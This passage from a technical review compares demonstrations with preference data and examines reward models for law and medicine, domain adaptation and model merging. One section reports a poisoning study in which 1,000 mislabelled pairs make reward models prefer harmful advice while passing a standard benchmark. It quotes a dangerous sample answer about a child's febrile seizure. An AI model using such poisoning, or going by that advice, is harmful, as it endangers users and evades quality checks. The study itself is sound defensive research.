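where $q$ is the share of drafts that graders rated better than the human work. GPT-5 had a share of 39%, and its drafts took about 4.5 minutes. The total comes to 360 minutes, compared with 404 for an expert working alone. The older GPT-4o had a share of only 12.5%, and using its drafts would have made the work slower. As $q$ approaches 1, the price of a demonstration falls towards the price of one review. Newer models than GPT-5 may already have reduced the gap considerably.

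This calculation treats every accepted draft as good. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an analysis of how researchers measure the time saved by AI, points out that *GDPval* assumes perfect review. If an expert misses an error in a draft, SFT will train the next model to repeat it.

### What developers actually pay

Published prices vary by a factor of more than a hundred, partly because they cover different kinds of work. Lambert puts a single piece of human preference data at about $1 or more in 2026, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. At $120 an hour, $1 buys 30 seconds of an expert's time and $10 buys five minutes. That is enough for a quick comparison, but not for two specialists to spend 15 minutes each on a pair of responses.

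Patwardhan and colleagues' estimates are much higher. They value the 109-minute review at $86 and doing the task at $361. Both figures are based on median US wages and work out at roughly $50 an hour. The researchers say these wages probably understate the market cost of people with this much experience. Three reviews would cost $258, still less than doing the task, before counting any discarded labels.

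These prices limit the size of a dataset. Lambert describes a preference data contract of about $500,000 as a smaller one. That sum would buy 50,000 labels at $10 each but only about 5,800 at $86. AI feedback costs far less than either, which helps explain why developers try to avoid buying expert labels.

### What the same budget achieves

A cheaper label is worth buying only if it improves the model enough. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) studied how to divide a fixed data budget between demonstrations and preference pairs. They carried out more than 1,000 training runs on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The four tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving grade-school mathematics problems.

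Each budget was between 100 and 20,000 examples. The researchers spent all of it on SFT, all of it on preference data, or split it between the two, with 75%, 50% or 25% going to SFT. They trained on the preference pairs with DPO and also tried KTO, a related method. In the main experiments, they assumed that a demonstration and a preference pair cost the same.

With fewer than about 1,000 examples, SFT alone gave the best results. As the budget grew, a larger share of preference data usually worked better. On summarisation, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT. In mathematics, though, Raghavendra and colleagues note that even the best mix improved only modestly on SFT alone.

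Using no demonstrations worked badly, especially in mathematics. The researchers call this the *cold-start problem*. A pretrained model often answers a mathematics problem with just a number, while the training data contain solutions in numbered steps. DPO penalises large departures from the model it starts with, so it is poorly suited to teaching a style of answer that the model rarely produces. A small amount of SFT teaches that style first. Assigning less than 10% of the budget to SFT improved results by 15% to 20% on tests such as GSM8K, a collection of grade-school problems.

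One problem shows the difference. A shopper must choose between a pair of boots and two pairs of heels that together cost $5 less than the boots. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other costs twice as much, so the boots cost $104. The four versions of Llama responded as follows:

| Training | Response |
|---|---|
| Pretraining only | $200, with no working |
| 1,000 demonstrations | Clear steps, but subtracted the $5 and reached $94 |
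| 10,000 preference pairs | Repeated one meaningless line of arithmetic and gave no answer |
| 1,000 demonstrations, then 9,000 preference pairs | Clear steps and the correct answer, $104 |

One problem is weak evidence, but the researchers found a similar pattern when they read 50 responses from each version. Preference training alone encouraged some step-by-step writing but did not teach the required format. Collecting only preferences in a specialised field therefore risks wasting many of them, particularly if the field's answers look very different from ordinary text.

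Raghavendra and colleagues then dropped the assumption of equal prices. For mathematics, they had used GPT-4o to produce the data, at $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per preference label, a ratio of about 2:1. They also simulated other ratios for mathematics and instruction following with Llama 3.1 8B, from 10:1, where a demonstration costs ten times as much as a preference label, to 1:5, where the label costs five times as much.

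After some initial SFT, preference data was still the better purchase at most of these ratios. Demonstrations did better when the budget was small or when they cost much less than preference labels. The 1:5 ratio most closely matches a specialised field where several experts must judge each pair. In the invented example, the most expensive pair costs 2.7 times as much as an unreviewed demonstration, which is between the simulated ratios of 1:1 and 1:5.

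The paper puts the cost of human labour at $0.50 to $1.00 for a demonstration and $0.67 for a preference label, and describes the ratio as between 2:1 and 1:1. But these prices give a ratio between about 0.75:1 and 1.5:1, so a demonstration could be cheaper than a preference label. The two prices also come from different studies, and elsewhere the paper describes the first as the cost of annotating a single example, which may not involve writing an answer. The prices are therefore weak evidence that people charge more to write answers than to judge them.

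None of the four tasks belongs to a specialised profession. Mathematics is the closest, but GPT-4o scored those solutions with access to the correct answer, which a doctor comparing two treatment plans often doesn't have. The threshold of 1,000 examples may also differ in medicine or law. But expert prices make small budgets more likely. At $60 each, 1,000 demonstrations cost $60,000, and a team that can't afford more should take the result for SFT seriously.

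### Teaching as a specialised case

Preference data can be worth a high price if a model learns something from them that it would not learn from demonstrations. For example, Google's *LearnLM* (2024) trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to tutor students according to instructions from a teacher or developer. Some instructions were strict, such as not revealing the answer, while others called for judgment, such as using a motivating tone.

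Each conversation in the SFT data began with an instruction describing the tutor's behaviour. For the preference data, raters assessed how well the model's replies followed such instructions, and Google used these labels to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. The team reports that SFT improved instruction following somewhat and that reinforcement learning was "significantly more effective", because preference judgments often captured subtle differences in how a tutor interpreted its instructions over a long conversation.

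The explanation is plausible. Suppose a tutor has been told to give only hints to a student stuck on an equation. A demonstration shows one suitable hint, while a preference between two hints can also show that one gives away too much, even though neither states the answer. Many tasks in medicine and law involve similar choices about emphasis or caution.

In Google's evaluation, education experts preferred LearnLM to the original Gemini 1.5 Pro by an average preference strength of 13%. LearnLM had received both new demonstrations and new preference data, so the gain could have come from either.

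Such comparisons also take a lot of expert work. For this evaluation, Google collected 2,360 conversations and recruited more than 200 people with advanced degrees and tutoring experience to assess them. About three experts reviewed each pair of conversations. LearnLM's conversations averaged 11 turns of 174 words and Gemini 1.5 Pro's averaged about 10 turns of 130, so a reviewer comparing one of each typically had to read over 3,000 words. Writing one good tutoring reply might well take less time than judging such a pair, though writing a whole conversation probably would not.

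A specialist can usually compare two answers in less time than it takes to write one. The stronger claim, that people can judge work they couldn't produce, is unreliable in these fields. Ordinary users' preferences often differed from those of the physicians in Lyu and colleagues' study. The time saved also doesn't guarantee a cheaper label once a developer pays for second opinions and discards doubtful verdicts. Lin and colleagues' premise that demonstrations are more accessible is therefore most convincing for material that professions have already written. For new data, whether the premise holds depends mainly on how many experts have to judge each pair.

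## Reward models trained without preference data from the field

A developer who can't afford specialist labels can still use a reward model trained on preferences about general conversation. How well this works depends on what the specialists would have contributed. A reward model needs knowledge of the field to identify the right answer, and a criterion for which answer is better, such as how heavily to count a factual error against an otherwise clear and complete answer. The underlying language model may already have the knowledge from pretraining. The criterion comes from preference data, and preferences from outside the field might teach it well enough if the annotators cared about accuracy.

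### A fluent answer about the wrong article

In one of the pairs that Huang and colleagues publish, the question asks for the content of Article 22 of China's Family Education Promotion Law. The chosen answer states in one sentence that parents and guardians should sensibly arrange a child's time for study, rest, recreation and exercise, avoid adding to the burden of study, and prevent internet addiction. The rejected answer is several times as long and sounds like a statute, but none of it is in Article 22. It describes the family as a child's first classroom, asks parents to raise their children personally, and forbids violence and discrimination.

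Someone who didn't know this law could easily prefer the longer answer. General preference data contain many choices by people in that position, and a reward model trained on these data can learn to favour complete, formal answers. That preference usually works for everyday questions, but here it selects the wrong answer. Adding more general preference pairs wouldn't fix the problem because they don't contain the text of Article 22. If the underlying model had memorised the article, a general preference for accuracy might be enough.

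In another pair, a company has failed to pay a fine of 70,000 yuan, and the question is what the authority should do. The chosen answer gives the surcharge as 3% of the fine per day, capped at the amount of the fine. The rejected answer is a neat numbered list that mentions only "a specified proportion". A reader with no legal training can see that the chosen answer is more specific. But it would look just as specific if it gave the rate as 5%, so a general criterion picks the better answer here only because the figure happens to be correct.

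### A benchmark for legal judgment

Huang and colleagues built their benchmark from 41 kinds of task at five levels: knowledge, understanding, analysis, decision and writing. About 30 models answered the questions. Except in the writing tasks, the models were prompted to give their reasoning before the final answer, since the reasoning can reveal errors that can't be seen in the answer alone.

Annotators with legal training wrote a list of criteria for each question. Fixed rules scored the answers that were easy to measure. A predicted prison sentence, for example, lost one point out of 100 for each month it differed from the reference sentence. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a Google model, scored the other answers against the criteria. Two answers qualified as a pair only if the better one led by at least 10% and ranked in the top half. Five master's students in law then checked the pairs, and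 the team kept only those where the student agreed with the automatic preference. The checking took 560 hours, or about 25 minutes for each of the 1,331 pairs in the final set.

In a blind second check of 5% of the pairs, human annotators agreed with one another 79% of the time and with the automatic preference 80% of the time. Human agreement by level ranged from 65% on analysis to 96% on writing, but these figures are very rough because the sample has only about 67 pairs. For the writing tasks, annotators could also read the automatic scorer's reasoning, which may have pushed them towards the same choice.

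Claude Opus 4.7, a general model from Anthropic, scored highest. Given only a judging prompt, it picked the chosen answer in 86.9% of pairs, ahead of two other general models, Claude Opus 4.5 at 85.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 83.7%. The best discriminative reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scored 78.1%. Another reward model of the same series and size, built on Llama 3.1, scored 70.9%.

Claude's score doesn't show that it judges legal answers better than the students. The students had removed every pair on which they disagreed with the automatic scorer, which probably left the clearer cases. Strong commercial models also wrote a larger share of the chosen answers, and medium-sized models were more common among the rejected ones, so a judge could gain some points by recognising a strong model's style.

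Huang and colleagues also tested whether reward models with higher benchmark scores lead to better answers in use. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, wrote four answers to each of 50 questions from LawBench and 50 from LexEval, two existing tests of legal ability. For each question, each of ten reward models then picked the answer it rated highest. Ranking the reward models by the quality of the answers they picked gave almost the same order as ranking them by benchmark score, with a rank correlation of 0.976, where 1 means identical orders.

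The differences in quality were small. A single answer from Qwen3-4B scored 51.0 on average, while answers chosen by Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored 52.4 and those chosen by Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the ten, scored 54.3. The top three were within 0.3 points of one another, too close to rank on 100 questions. LawBench also supplied three of the benchmark's tasks, so the check isn't entirely independent. The check is still reasonable evidence that the benchmark separates good legal judges from poor ones, though weaker than a reader might infer from the figure of 0.976.

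### How much general preferences add

Huang and colleagues conclude that general preferences "hardly transfer" to law, because general models given a judging prompt outscored most reward models. But Claude Opus 4.7 and an 8-billion-parameter reward model differ in far more than preference training. Comparing each reward model with the untuned model from the same family better measures the effect of that training. The table shows this comparison for five discriminative reward models, with changes in percentage points.

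| Reward model | Untuned model's score | Reward model's score | Overall change | Knowledge | Analysis | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 75.7% | 78.1% | +2.5 | +0.7 | +4.1 | +2.9 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 67.4% | 70.9% | +3.5 | 0.0 | +7.3 | +6.9 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.2 3B | 56.2% | 71.4% | +15.2 | +5.4 | +21.2 | +14.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B RM-RB2 | 67.4% | 68.9% | +1.5 | −7.8 | +6.8 | +4.9 |
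| Skywork v0.2, Llama 3.1 8B (older) | 67.4% | 67.0% | −0.3 | −6.9 | −0.4 | +4.6 |

Four of the five reward models did better than related untuned models, so some of what they learned does transfer to the field. Two generative reward models also gained about 2.5 points each. On a test of this size, chance can move a score by about two points in either direction, so most of these gains are weak evidence individually. They are also small for the amount of training data, since the Skywork-V2 models learned from 26 million preference pairs. The choice of base model mattered more than the reward training, as untuned Qwen3 8B outscored the Skywork-V2 reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B.

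The exception is the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which gained 15 points. The untuned models had to compare two long answers and output a verdict, while the discriminative reward models scored each answer separately. The untuned 3-billion-parameter model scored 56.2%, barely better than guessing, perhaps because it couldn't handle the comparison prompt. Much of its gain may come from the easier task of scoring one answer at a time.

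In all five rows, the reward model improved less on knowledge than on analysis or decision. It may have learned a criterion but little law from general preferences. It may also have learned only to favour longer answers, which would help most on analysis and decision. Chosen answers were 3% longer than rejected ones on the knowledge tasks, but 48% longer on analysis and 88% longer on decision. Comparing these results with a rule that always picks the longer answer would help to separate the two explanations.

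Other results from the benchmark suggest that missing knowledge is a large part of the problem. When Huang and colleagues retested five general models with a reference answer in the prompt, all five scored higher. Training on legal text isn't necessarily enough, though, since the specialist model LegalOne-8B scored only 74.7%.

### Judging answers about medical images

In *Med-RewardBench*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models as judges of answers to questions about medical images. They took questions from five public datasets and kept those that fewer than three of five small models answered correctly. After medical professionals reviewed these, 1,026 questions remained, covering 13 parts of the body. Twelve models supplied the answers. Three general practitioners, each with four to five years of experience, then compared two answers to every question on accuracy, relevance,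 comprehensiveness, creativity, responsiveness and overall quality.

The best judge was OpenAI's o1, which matched the doctors' preferences 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The five models built for medicine scored between 51% and 58%, so a model can have extensive medical training and still judge medical answers poorly. These are all older models, and current ones may do much better. None was a discriminative reward model, so the results are only indirect evidence of how a reward model trained on general preferences would perform.

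The doctors' labels may also limit the scores. As evidence of consistency, Ding and colleagues report that at least two of the three doctors agreed on every item they rechecked, but this is always true when three people choose between two answers. Their report of complete agreement on most of the six dimensions is more useful, though this check covered only 84 cases.

Ding and colleagues then tried to improve a judge without any preference data from doctors. They took 10,000 other questions and treated answers from a 72-billion-parameter model as chosen and answers from a 2-billion-parameter model as rejected. Training Qwen2-VL-7B on these pairs with DPO raised its score from 52.2% to 54.9%. SFT on the larger model's answers alone raised it to 57.5%. The judge seems to have learned little about doctors' preferences from pairs labelled by model size.

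### The cost of switching datasets

Preferences can transfer badly even between datasets of general conversations. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one dataset and tested them on others of the same broad type, using three datasets about helpfulness and three about avoiding harm.

A reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B was trained on HelpSteer3 with its original human labels. It agreed with 79.3% of the preferences in HelpSteer3's test set but only 61.0% of those in Anthropic Helpful, another set of human preferences. The same base model trained on Anthropic Helpful reached 72.6% there, about 12 points higher, even though both sets of labels were meant to reward helpful answers.

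The researchers were mainly interested in *weak-to-strong* training, in which a small model labels pairs for a larger one. The small model first learns from human labels on half of a dataset. It then labels the other half, and the larger model learns only from those labels. A field with a few expert labels and many unlabelled answers is in a similar position.

Averaged over all the datasets, a large model trained on the small model's labels was only 1.0 point less accurate on its own dataset than one trained on the original labels. A large model trained on the original labels of a different dataset was 5.2 points worse than one trained on the target dataset. In these experiments, then, the small model's imperfect labels for the target dataset were more useful than original labels from another dataset. If the same holds in law or medicine, a developer with a modest budget for expert labels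 should use it to train an in-field labeller before buying more general data. The small model here learned from thousands of human labels, and a field with only a few hundred might not be able to train a useful labeller.

The experiments don't isolate the reason for poor transfer. Prompts average 565 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 162 in Anthropic Helpful, and chosen answers average 389 and 56. The datasets also differ in their annotation rules and in the people and models that wrote the answers. None of them is limited to a specialised field, so the loss when a reward model trained on general chat is applied to law could be larger or smaller than 5.2 points.

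Le and colleagues suspect that training on one dataset damages features of the pretrained model that would be useful elsewhere. Their method, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the original model and adds a penalty when the internal representation of an answer moves too far from the copy's. Across the datasets, it reduced the average shortfall on unfamiliar data from 6.4 points to 5.5 in weak-to-strong training. This improvement is modest, and most of the remaining shortfall comes from changing datasets.

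### What 1,000 pairs can change

The obvious alternative is to train a general reward model further on a small set of expert pairs. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) shows how strongly such a set can affect the model, in an experiment with the two 8-billion-parameter Skywork-V2 models that also appear in the legal benchmark.

For each training run, a language model wrote 1,000 pairs of answers, one sound and one harmful, in a single field, either medicine or finance. The harmful answer was deliberately labelled as chosen. In one medical pair, a parent describes a two-year-old who had a seizure during a fever and now seems well. Both answers correctly suggest a febrile seizure. The sound answer tells the parent to have the child seen that day because it was a first seizure and a doctor needs to rule out something serious, such as meningitis. The harmful answer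 says there is usually no need to rush to the emergency department.

The researchers tested the results on 799 new pairs that a different language model had written across eight fields. The original Llama-based reward model never preferred the harmful answer. After training on medical pairs, it did so in 86% of pairs from the seven other fields, including 97% of legal pairs. After training on financial pairs, it preferred the harmful answer in 97% of pairs from the other fields. The same data had less effect on ordinary language models. Training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO raised its preference for the harmful answers from 25% to about 70%.

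A standard test would have revealed little of the problem. On RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models, the altered Llama versions lost about 5 points and still outscored the unaltered Qwen version. They also preferred the harmful answer less often on broad questions unrelated to advice, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, choosing it in 17% of pairs after medical training and 37% after financial training.

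These results seem to conflict with those of Le and colleagues, who found that preferences transferred poorly between datasets even within general chat. Puri and Prakash used the same kind of pair in training and testing and changed mainly the subject, which may explain the difference. Their reward model could also already tell sound advice from harmful advice in every field, since it began by ranking all 799 pairs correctly, so training only had to reverse the criterion. This suggests that a criterion learned in medicine can carry over to law fairly easily when the model already has the relevant knowledge, but not that 1,000 medical pairs would teach a model any law.

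Puri and Prakash's control run is more relevant to ordinary practice, because no honest expert set would have all its labels reversed. It used 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the more polite one was labelled as chosen. The resulting Llama-based model preferred harmful advice in 9.5% of the test pairs overall and in 22% of the medical ones. The polite answers tended to be less specific, and the harmful answers in the test tended to be reassuring, so the model may have learned to favour reassurance. An expert set in which the better answers happen to be gentler could have the same side effect.

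The control also greatly reduced the differences between scores. The score combines the scoring layer's weights $w$ with $h$, the vector of numbers that represents the answer inside the model:

$$r = w \cdot h = \|w\|\,\|h\|\cos\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the angle between the two vectors, and a smaller angle gives a higher score. In the original Llama-based model, the average angle was 77.9° for sound answers and 92.8° for harmful ones, a difference of 14.9°. Politeness training reduced the difference to 1.2°, with sound answers still scoring higher. Training on harmful preferences reduced it further and then reversed it, so that harmful answers scored higher, with angles 1.0° to 1.4° smaller.

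After 10 of the 63 training steps, or about 160 pairs, the difference in angle had narrowed by 70%, although the model still preferred sound advice in most cases. Once the difference is that small, a small further change is enough to reverse which advice the model prefers. Puri and Prakash haven't shown that the narrowing is necessary for a reversal, and both of their reward models come from the same developer.

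Smaller score differences also matter when the reward model still ranks answers correctly. In the control, the average lead of a sound answer over a harmful one fell from 37 points to 3. This wouldn't affect best-of-n as long as the order of the answers stayed the same. In reinforcement learning with the same $\beta$, though, the penalty for moving away from the reference model would count about twelve times as much relative to the reward, unless the developer rescaled the scores. Anyone who adds a small expert set to a general reward model should therefore compare the size of the model's score differences before and after training, and retest the model on questions from other fields. The study didn't train a policy on the reward model's scores, so it remains unclear how much of the harm would pass to one.

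### Aligning a labelled field with an unlabelled one

Another approach uses unlabelled answers from the target field. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) describes one version, DIAL, which needs preference pairs from a source domain, such as English forum posts, and unlabelled prompts and answers from the target domain.

DIAL adds two small output layers to a language model. The first is a normal scoring layer that learns from the source pairs. The second, called a critic, learns to give source and target texts different values. The language model then adjusts its internal representations to make the two sets of texts harder for the critic to separate. If training succeeds, good answers from both domains have similar representations, and the scoring layer gives them similar scores.

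The method has a theoretical justification. Let $\epsilon_S$ and $\epsilon_T$ be the reward model's error in the source and target domains. Let $W$ be the Wasserstein distance between the domains, which measures how far one would have to move the examples in one to match those in the other. If $K$ limits how sharply the reward can change between similar answers, then

$$\epsilon_T \le \epsilon_S + \tfrac{K}{2}\,W$$

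Training is meant to reduce both terms on the right. The bound assumes that the same true ranking of answers applies in both domains. This assumption is reasonable for a question and its translation, but less so for casual legal advice and a court filing.

Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL on four kinds of transfer with Gemma-2b, a small Google model. The first three results in the table are accuracies, and the last is a rank correlation with human scores.

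| Source and target | Source preferences only | DIAL | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English forum answers to Korean, Thai and Chinese translations | 0.621 | 0.661 | 0.659 |
| Tidied forum answers to the original posts | 0.671 | 0.703 | 0.727 |
| 10 labelled safety examples to the full dataset | 0.845 | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| Fragments of student arguments to whole essays | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

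DIAL did as well as training on target labels when the target was a translation of the same kind of material. It closed a little over half of the gap for untidy posts and about half for the safety examples, but only about 14% for the essays. A simpler method, which added an SFT loss on the chosen source answers, did slightly better on the essays, scoring 0.562. Judging a whole essay requires attention to things that a fragment doesn't contain, such as how the argument fits together. Moving from general chat to professional work is probably more like moving from fragments to essays than like translation.

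The forum data come from Stanford Human Preferences. DIAL raised accuracy on Korean translations of the dataset's legal advice section from 0.60 to 0.68, though accuracy here measures agreement with Reddit readers rather than lawyers.

The safety result is the most encouraging for a field with very few labels, since DIAL used just 10 labelled examples, though it also used 130,000 unlabelled ones from the same dataset. Accuracy depended heavily on which 10 examples it received, and was 0.85 with one set and 0.97 with another. A specialist choosing examples by hand might do better than a random draw, but would have no easy way to tell a good set from a poor one without more labels.

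DIAL can also align the wrong things. Wu and Choudhury describe a source task where the correct choice is the vegetable among fruits and a target task where it is the fruit among vegetables. The model could match fruits with vegetables and do perfectly on the source task, but still not learn to find the odd one out. In law, it might match confident answers in the two domains without matching correct ones.

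The researchers also used unlabelled answers to address the problem of preference data going out of date. During reinforcement learning, they repeatedly realigned the reward model with fresh answers from the policy, which required no new preference labels. On a test of when to comply with a request and when to refuse, the policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model.

### Asking experts for features

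An older approach reduces what the reward model has to learn from preferences. In *Leveraging Domain Knowledge for Efficient Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Nath, Siledar and colleagues (2024) worked on summaries of customer reviews for an online shop. With experts from an e-commerce company, they chose seven qualities of a good summary. It should cover the product's features and report customers' opinions fully and faithfully. It should also be concise and relevant, use correct language and contain no invented content.

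Mistral-7B, a general model, scored each summary on all seven features. A small neural network then learned to combine those scores into one reward, using 940 pairs that domain experts had judged. The network received only the scores, so it just had to learn how much each feature mattered, which takes far fewer examples than learning from the text what makes a summary good. The researchers could also see which features had the most influence.

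Human judges preferred the resulting system's summaries to those from the previous best system 68% of the time. Nath and colleagues claim that the method reduced the preference data needed by a factor of more than 21, but they compared their 940 pairs with the smallest public preference dataset, which covers a different task. They didn't train an ordinary reward model on summaries to see how many pairs it would need, so the actual reduction is unknown.

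In this design, experts choose the features and their preferences set the weights, but Mistral-7B has to recognise whether a summary has each feature. This is feasible when the prompt contains the source reviews, so the model can check the summary against them. A medical version might give a very high weight to the feature "the dose is correct", but the reward would still be wrong whenever the scoring model could not identify the correct dose.

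## Merging an instruction-tuned model into a reward model

A reward model that can't recognise the correct dose lacks medical knowledge that a model trained on thousands of worked medical answers may already have. *Model merging* combines the weights of two such models by arithmetic, without further training. In DogeRM, Lin and colleagues merged a domain-tuned model with a reward model trained on general preferences. The general preferences should supply the criterion for a good answer, and the domain-tuned model should supply the knowledge to apply it. The method then requires only instruction data from the field, or a model already trained on it.

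A domain-tuned model has been trained to write answers but not to score them. It is an empirical question whether averaging its weights with those of a reward model makes its knowledge useful for judging.

### Why averaging weights can work

Averaging the weights of two unrelated models, even good ones, normally produces a useless model, partly because the order of a network's hidden units is arbitrary. If the tenth unit responds to numbers in one model and to French in the other, the averaged unit responds to neither properly. Averaging would fail even if the two networks computed exactly the same thing with their units in a different order.

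Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model mostly avoid this problem. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so each unit keeps roughly its original function. The loss also tends to stay low along the straight line between two such models, a property known as *linear mode connectivity*. Their survey gives a bound for two models $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ that are both near a minimum of the same loss $\ell$:

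$$\ell\Big(\frac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\Big) - \frac{\ell(\theta_1)+\ell(\theta_2)}{2} \le \frac{S}{8}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|^2$$

Here $S$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. The closer the two models are, the less damage averaging can do. But the bound applies to a single loss, while DogeRM averages models trained on different losses. The bound is therefore a reason to try merging, but it doesn't predict how well the merged model will judge.

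It helps to write a merge in terms of *task vectors*. A task vector $\tau$ is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the weights it started from, $\theta_0$. *Task arithmetic* adds scaled task vectors to the starting model:

$$\theta_{\text{merge}} = \theta_0 + \lambda_1 \tau_1 + \lambda_2 \tau_2$$

If the two scales sum to 1, the merged model is a weighted average of the two fine-tuned models. The vectors conflict when one raises a weight that the other lowers. The TIES method keeps only the largest changes in each vector and resolves each conflict in favour of the direction with the larger total change. The DARE method drops changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

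Merging models usually loses some of what they learned. In *Altair-Nidhogg*, Khan, Kumar R and Akhil P (2026) fine-tuned several specialists from a small model that scores the options of a multiple-choice question, each with one extra skill. Moving the plain version's weights halfway towards a specialist's kept between 75% and 83% of the gain for three skills, but only 33% for the fourth, which was ignoring misleading instructions planted in the text. The model has 421 million parameters and its data are synthetic, so the percentages may not carry over to large language models, but they suggest that some skills survive averaging much better than others.

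### The merge step by step

All the models in the main DogeRM experiments started as Llama 2 7B. To make the reward model, Lin and colleagues first trained one copy on 10,000 general instructions. They then added a scoring layer and trained the model with the usual pairwise loss on UltraFeedback, a set of general prompts with preferences from GPT-4.

For the domain models, they downloaded MetaMath-7B and MAmmoTH-7B, which other researchers had tuned on mathematics. They couldn't find a programming model with a well-documented training history, so they trained their own on about 185,000 synthetic examples. It solved 31.7% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, compared with 12.2% for plain Llama 2.

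The merge treats three parts of the network differently:

- **Transformer layers.** These make up most of the model, and the merge takes a weighted average of every weight in them.
- **Token embeddings.** These are the vectors that represent each token at the input. Tokens that both models share get the same weighted average, and a token that only one model has keeps that model's vector.
- **Output layer.** The merged model keeps the reward model's scoring layer and discards the layer that the domain model used to predict the next token.

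For the transformer layers, the formula is

$$\theta^{\text{merge}}_{\text{trans}} = \lambda\,\theta^{\text{SFT}}_{\text{trans}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta^{\text{RM}}_{\text{trans}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the *merge weight*, the share that comes from the domain-tuned model. A value of 0 leaves the reward model unchanged, and a value of 1 puts its scoring layer on top of the domain model's transformer layers.

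A developer chooses $\lambda$ on a small validation set from the target field, so the method still needs some preference pairs from that field, though far fewer than training would. The main results all use $\lambda = 0.35$. The merge is only arithmetic. Training the reward model took 8 hours on V100 graphics processors and training the programming model took 12, but a developer who can download a suitable model can skip that training.

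### An example with two weights

Suppose a reward model has only two weights, one for an answer's style and one for its correctness. General preferences have taught it to reward style alone, so its weights are (1, 0). The domain model's weights are (0.2, 1). With $\lambda = 0.35$, the merged weights are

$$0.35 \times (0.2,\ 1) + 0.65 \times (1,\ 0) = (0.72,\ 0.35)$$

Suppose a correct but plainly written answer has features (0.2, 1) and a polished wrong one has (0.6, 0). The original reward model scores them 0.2 and 0.6, ranking the wrong answer higher. The merged model reverses the order, with scores of 0.494 and 0.432. This reversal happens once $\lambda$ passes about 0.30. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the wrong answer would still be ahead, by 0.504 to 0.368.

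The example assumes that each weight plays the same role in both models, which a shared starting point makes plausible. It also assumes that the domain model has a weight on correctness that works as a score. MAmmoTH learned to write solutions, but no one trained it to score correct ones higher. Its knowledge helps only if correct and incorrect answers differ inside the merged network in a way the reward model's scoring layer already responds to.

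The example is also linear, so merging the weights has the same effect as averaging the two models' scores. For a real network, this is only approximately true, and only when the changes are small. *Merge and Guide* (2025) supports the approximation for value models, which predict the eventual reward of an unfinished answer. Merging their weights gave nearly the same results as averaging their predictions, though averaging was slightly better in one case. However, all of those models had learned to produce scores.

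### Results in mathematics and programming

Lin and colleagues tested the merged models on RewardBench and Auto-J Eval, two collections of answer pairs with known preferences. They also ran best-of-16 on Llama 2 7B Chat's answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and MBPP, a set of entry-level Python tasks. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Test | Original reward model | With MetaMath | With MAmmoTH | With programming model |
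|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, mathematics | 68.2 | 79.6 | 85.2 | 71.8 |
| RewardBench, code | 78.9 | 85.7 | 84.1 | 84.3 |
| RewardBench, Chat | 95.8 | 95.8 | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| RewardBench, Chat-Hard | 47.6 | 44.5 | 44.7 | 45.6 |
| RewardBench, Safety | 44.6 | 43.5 | 43.8 | 43.9 |
| Auto-J, mathematics | 84.4 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| Auto-J, code | 76.2 | 79.8 | 79.8 | 82.1 |
| GSM8K, best-of-16 | 35.3 | 40.7 | 40.5 | Not reported |
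| MBPP, best-of-16 | 17.2 | Not reported | Not reported | 17.2 |

The largest gain was 17 points, on RewardBench mathematics with MAmmoTH. The paper's text gives RewardBench coding gains of 5.2 points for MetaMath and 5.8 for MAmmoTH, but its table of scores, reproduced above, gives 6.8 and 5.2.

The rise of about 5 points on GSM8K matters more in practice, because it means the reward model picked correct answers more often. At least one of the domain models had been trained on similar problems, since MetaMath's developers built its training questions from GSM8K and another mathematics collection, without using their test questions.

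The MBPP score didn't change. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a low ceiling, since even a perfect judge can't pick a correct program if none of the 16 is correct. The low sampling temperature probably contributed too. The programs were sampled at 0.1, compared with 1.0 for the mathematics answers, so many of the 16 must have been nearly identical.

Chat-Hard contains pairs that are difficult to separate, including some designed to mislead model judges. All three merges lowered the Chat-Hard score by 2 to 3 points and the Safety score by about 1 point. These losses are small, but the original reward model already scored below the 50% expected from guessing in both categories.

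A second experiment merged a reward model based on Mistral 7B with MAmmoTH2-7B-Plus. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 55.0% to 85.0% in mathematics but fell from 93.5% to 92.6% in code. Best-of-16 accuracy on GSM8K rose from 44.2% to 46.6%. The researchers also merged two domains at once, giving MAmmoTH and the programming model a weight of 0.2 each and the Llama-based reward model 0.6. The resulting model scored 85.2% on mathematics and 83.0% on code, close to the best single-domain merges.

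### Choosing the merge weight

Lin and colleagues also tried every value of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. Accuracy on RewardBench fell when $\lambda$ was large, and they recommend a value between 0.2 and 0.5. In the two-weight example, by contrast, $\lambda = 1$ would give weights of (0.2, 1), and the correct answer would win by 1.04 to 0.12. In a real network, a large $\lambda$ probably changes the internal representations so much that the scoring layer no longer fits them.

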